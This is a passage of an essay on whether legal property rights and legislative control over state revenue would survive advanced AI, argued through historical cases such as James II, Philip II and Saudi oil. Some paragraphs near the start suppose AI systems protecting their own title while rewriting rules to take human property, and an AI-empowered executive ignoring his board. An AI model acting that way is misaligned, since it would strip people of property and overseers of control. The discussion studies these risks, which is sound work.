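All these arguments assume that legal title would still protect its holder. In *On Owning Galaxies*, Lermen (2026) rejects the idea that today's AI shares will one day buy planets. He thinks property rights are only "entries in government databases", which hold because somebody powerful enforces them. The Aztecs' wealth did not protect them from the Spanish. Similarly, a chief executive who controlled a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would hardly resign because his board had the legal right to dismiss him. If Lermen is right, the shareholders of AI companies, who look safest in the table above, could be among the first to lose their property.

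A reply beneath *On Owning Galaxies* argues that companies may go on training AI to follow written rules, which include obeying the law. Anyone who wanted to change those rules for his own benefit would have to get past colleagues, shareholders and the government. The people in charge would also be rich, with little reason to abolish money and little time to do it. Critics answer that rules written for chatbots may not control a far more capable system. The history of public finance cannot settle that dispute, but if the critics are right, neither taxpayers nor the state would have much to bargain with.

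In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi proposes letting AI systems with stable goals earn wages and own shares, land and bonds, though he does not think current systems qualify. Systems that relied on property law would lose by undermining it, so they would have a reason to leave human property alone. But British landowners relied on property law too, and they still used Parliament to enclose land where commoners grazed their animals. AI systems could likewise protect the kinds of title they held themselves and rewrite the rules for the others.

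A more ordinary danger is that owners might not be able to prove what they own. *Keeping Capital Is the Challenge* points out that investors rely on trustworthy records and on courts that act on them. If AI makes convincing forgeries easy to produce, a shareholder may struggle to show that he owns his shares or has received every dividend. Reputable record keepers could limit the damage, and England managed for centuries without a general land registry.

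People might also keep their property but matter less. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares people who own all the capital at the start of an AI boom with the feudal aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. A comment on *Give AIs a stake in the future* adds that groups which lose their economic power rarely, if ever, keep their political power. British landowners, however, still had great influence in Parliament in the 1830s, decades after the first factories. A legislature can therefore keep protecting its members' property while the source of a country's wealth changes, though AI could bring that change much faster.

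Kulveit's *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* criticizes economists for usually assuming that society's basic structure will survive advanced AI. The criticism applies to any forecast in which people live comfortably on dividends, because such a forecast assumes that somebody will enforce their right to them.

### Three budgets

The terminable share, which measured Parliament's hold over James II and William III, gives a rough idea of how much AI revenue would free a government from its legislature. Take three governments that each receive 100 a year. Part of the money is independent revenue from AI, and the legislature can end the rest with one year's notice. With the same 10 per cent discount rate as before, the terminable share is

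(100 − independent revenue) ÷ 1.1 ÷ 100.

| Independent revenue | Revenue the legislature can end | Terminable share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 82% |
| 70 | 30 | 27% |
| 92 | 8 | 7% |

A government would have to draw about 92 per cent of its income from AI, free of legislative control, to be as independent as James II was. The Saudi government received about that share of its revenue from oil in 2011. The United States government gets nowhere near that share from AI, and Congress would control the spending of most AI revenue anyway.

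Castile shows the limits of this measure. At its peak, in 1587–89, American silver supplied 29 per cent of the Crown's revenue:

(100 − 29) ÷ 1.1 ÷ 100 = 0.65.

The result, 65 per cent, is close to William's 69 per cent, even on the generous assumption that the Cortes could have ended all the other revenue within a year. Yet William had to let Parliament control his spending, while Philip II had conceded almost no control over his.

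The formula leaves out what a ruler can borrow. Philip's loans let him go to war before he asked the Cortes for money. An independent income of P a year can pay the interest on a debt of P ÷ i, where i is the interest rate. With 29 a year and a rate of 10 per cent, a ruler could borrow 290, nearly three years' total revenue. Modern governments usually borrow at lower rates. At 4 per cent, the first government in the table could borrow 250 against an independent income of 10.

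Once a government has borrowed this much, all of its independent income goes to its lenders, so it loses the independence that let it borrow. But by then it has spent the money, perhaps on a war that the legislature cannot safely abandon. Control over new debt therefore matters at least as much as control over taxes. The US Congress can refuse to raise the federal debt limit, but Saudi Arabia has no elected legislature that could stop the king from borrowing.

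The formula also leaves out whom the legislature represents. A legislature that answered mainly to AI companies could have the power to cut off most of a government's revenue and still leave other property owners unprotected.

### What a rich government might still want

A government with ample AI revenue might not need its subjects' property. Charles I and Philip II seized property when they were short of money. James II had enough money and made no comparable seizures. A rich government can also afford to compensate people when it needs their land.

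But rulers also seize property for other reasons, as in the Saudi arrests of 2017, which arose from a power struggle. New revenue can also lead a ruler to expand his plans until he is short of money again, as silver did with Philip II. Competition to build AI could leave a state short of money too, since a government that feared falling behind might spend its AI revenue as fast as it came in.

AI would also make some property more tempting to take. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. A government in a hurry to build data centres might compel owners to sell, as Parliament did for turnpike roads. Owners with clear titles would probably be paid, but people who could not prove their rights might receive nothing, as happened to some English commoners. A rich government could afford to treat such people better, but it would have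 no financial need to.

### What can leave the country

Some owners can protect themselves by moving their property. In *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government* (1985), Robert Bates and Donald Lien argue that rulers who wanted revenue gave more influence over policy to owners who could move or hide their wealth, because those owners could do so if they disliked a ruler's policies. Landowners had less leverage of this kind because they could not move their fields. Kuwait's pearl merchants had this leverage because they could sail away.

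A standard formula shows how much mobility can matter. Suppose the property available to tax shrinks in proportion to (1−t)^ε as the tax rate, t, rises. The rate that raises the most revenue is then

t = 1 ÷ (1 + ε).

The ruler's best rate would be 80 per cent for property that can hardly move, with an ε of perhaps 0.25, and 25 per cent for property that moves easily, with an ε of perhaps 3.

A finished data centre is hard to move, which makes it more like a field than a pearling boat. Its owner could ship the chips abroad with some trouble, but not the building or its power supply. This suggests that a government could tax it heavily or take it over, as many governments took over oilfields in the 1970s.

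But a government that seized a data centre might gain less than it expected. Researchers can emigrate, and a company can copy its model files and run them elsewhere. The chips also lose value as better ones appear. Carvalho reports that one Taiwanese company made 92 per cent of the world's advanced processors and a single Dutch company made the equipment for printing them. Most governments would therefore need foreign suppliers to keep a seized data centre up to date. An oil well also needs equipment and engineers, but the oil does not become obsolete within a few years.

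Governments can block some of these exits with export controls and travel bans. But a company can still build its next data centre in another country, so a government that wants more investment has a reason to respect companies' property rights in what they have already built.

Bates and Lien's reasoning implies that homeowners have little of this kind of leverage, because they cannot take their houses abroad. They can threaten to take their skills and income tax abroad, but a government will worry less about that if AI can do their jobs.

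### Whether AI needs more lenders

AI may increase a government's need for lenders, at least while the country is building data centres. In January 2025, the backers of Stargate, a joint venture, announced at the White House that they planned to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure in the United States. Carvalho expects the government itself to finance more of the industry. If it borrowed the money, it would have to keep its lenders' trust, as Britain did during the Seven Years' War.

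The lenders' hold over the government could weaken once the data centres were running, because the government would already have their money. Their hold would last longer if the equipment needed frequent replacement. Suppose chips make up 60% of what a government spends on data centres, and last five years. Replacing them would then cost an average of 12% of the original spending each year. Unless the data centres earned enough to cover that, the government would need new loans and would have to keep its lenders satisfied.

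Small investors could share in this protection, as Dutch holders of British stock probably did. A teacher whose pension fund holds government bonds would benefit from the government's need to reassure large investors, but that need would not protect her house.

Lenders to a private AI company have less influence over the state. They can refuse the company another loan, but this matters to the government only if it has guaranteed the company's debts or needs the company's taxes or technology.

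### Courts and elections

Courts and elections may protect owners whose money the government does not need. Many retired people in rich democracies receive more from the state than they pay in taxes, yet governments do not seize their houses. They can vote, and the laws that protect them also protect working taxpayers. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but relatively democratic countries did not.

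Norway's courts and parliament have coped well with a large resource income, but taxpayers there have always mattered to the government. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that institutions would weaken if taxpayers no longer mattered. Judges and officials have discretion in applying the law, and governments may hand more of that work to AI. AI could also draft laws so complicated that property owners would need their own AI to defend their rights.

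Inequality could turn democracy itself into a danger for large owners. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, model a country in which one group owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. Automation raises the owners' share of income, which makes workers more likely to revolt and confiscate the capital. A worker who stays at home earns a wage, w. One who revolts gives up the wage and bears a cost, c, but gains a benefit, b, if the revolt succeeds. He joins only if he puts the chance of success at or above

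(w + c) ÷ b.

In the model, b rises with the income from capital. With invented values of 50 for the wage w, 10 for c and 100 for b, a worker needs a 60 per cent chance of success. If automation cuts w to 20 and raises b to 150, he needs only a 20 per cent chance.

A state that represents the owners can respond by limiting automation, sharing some of the gains or repressing the workers. The cost of sharing grows as automation advances, while repression costs a fixed proportion of output. The owners therefore end up preferring repression, unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. In a version of the model that begins with a democracy, they eventually support a coup.

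In this forecast, unlike the one that follows from the dependence argument, the owners try to keep their property by taking away everyone else's vote. The model assumes that the state acts for the owners as a group, with no separate ruler who might rob them the way Charles I robbed London's merchants. It also assumes that workers don't own houses or pensions.

In many democracies a large share of voters own one or the other, which gives them a reason to support laws that protect property in general. If they lost their wages, they might still vote for a heavy tax on AI companies. Such a tax would not necessarily drive the companies away, since oil companies have stayed in Norway despite heavy taxes.
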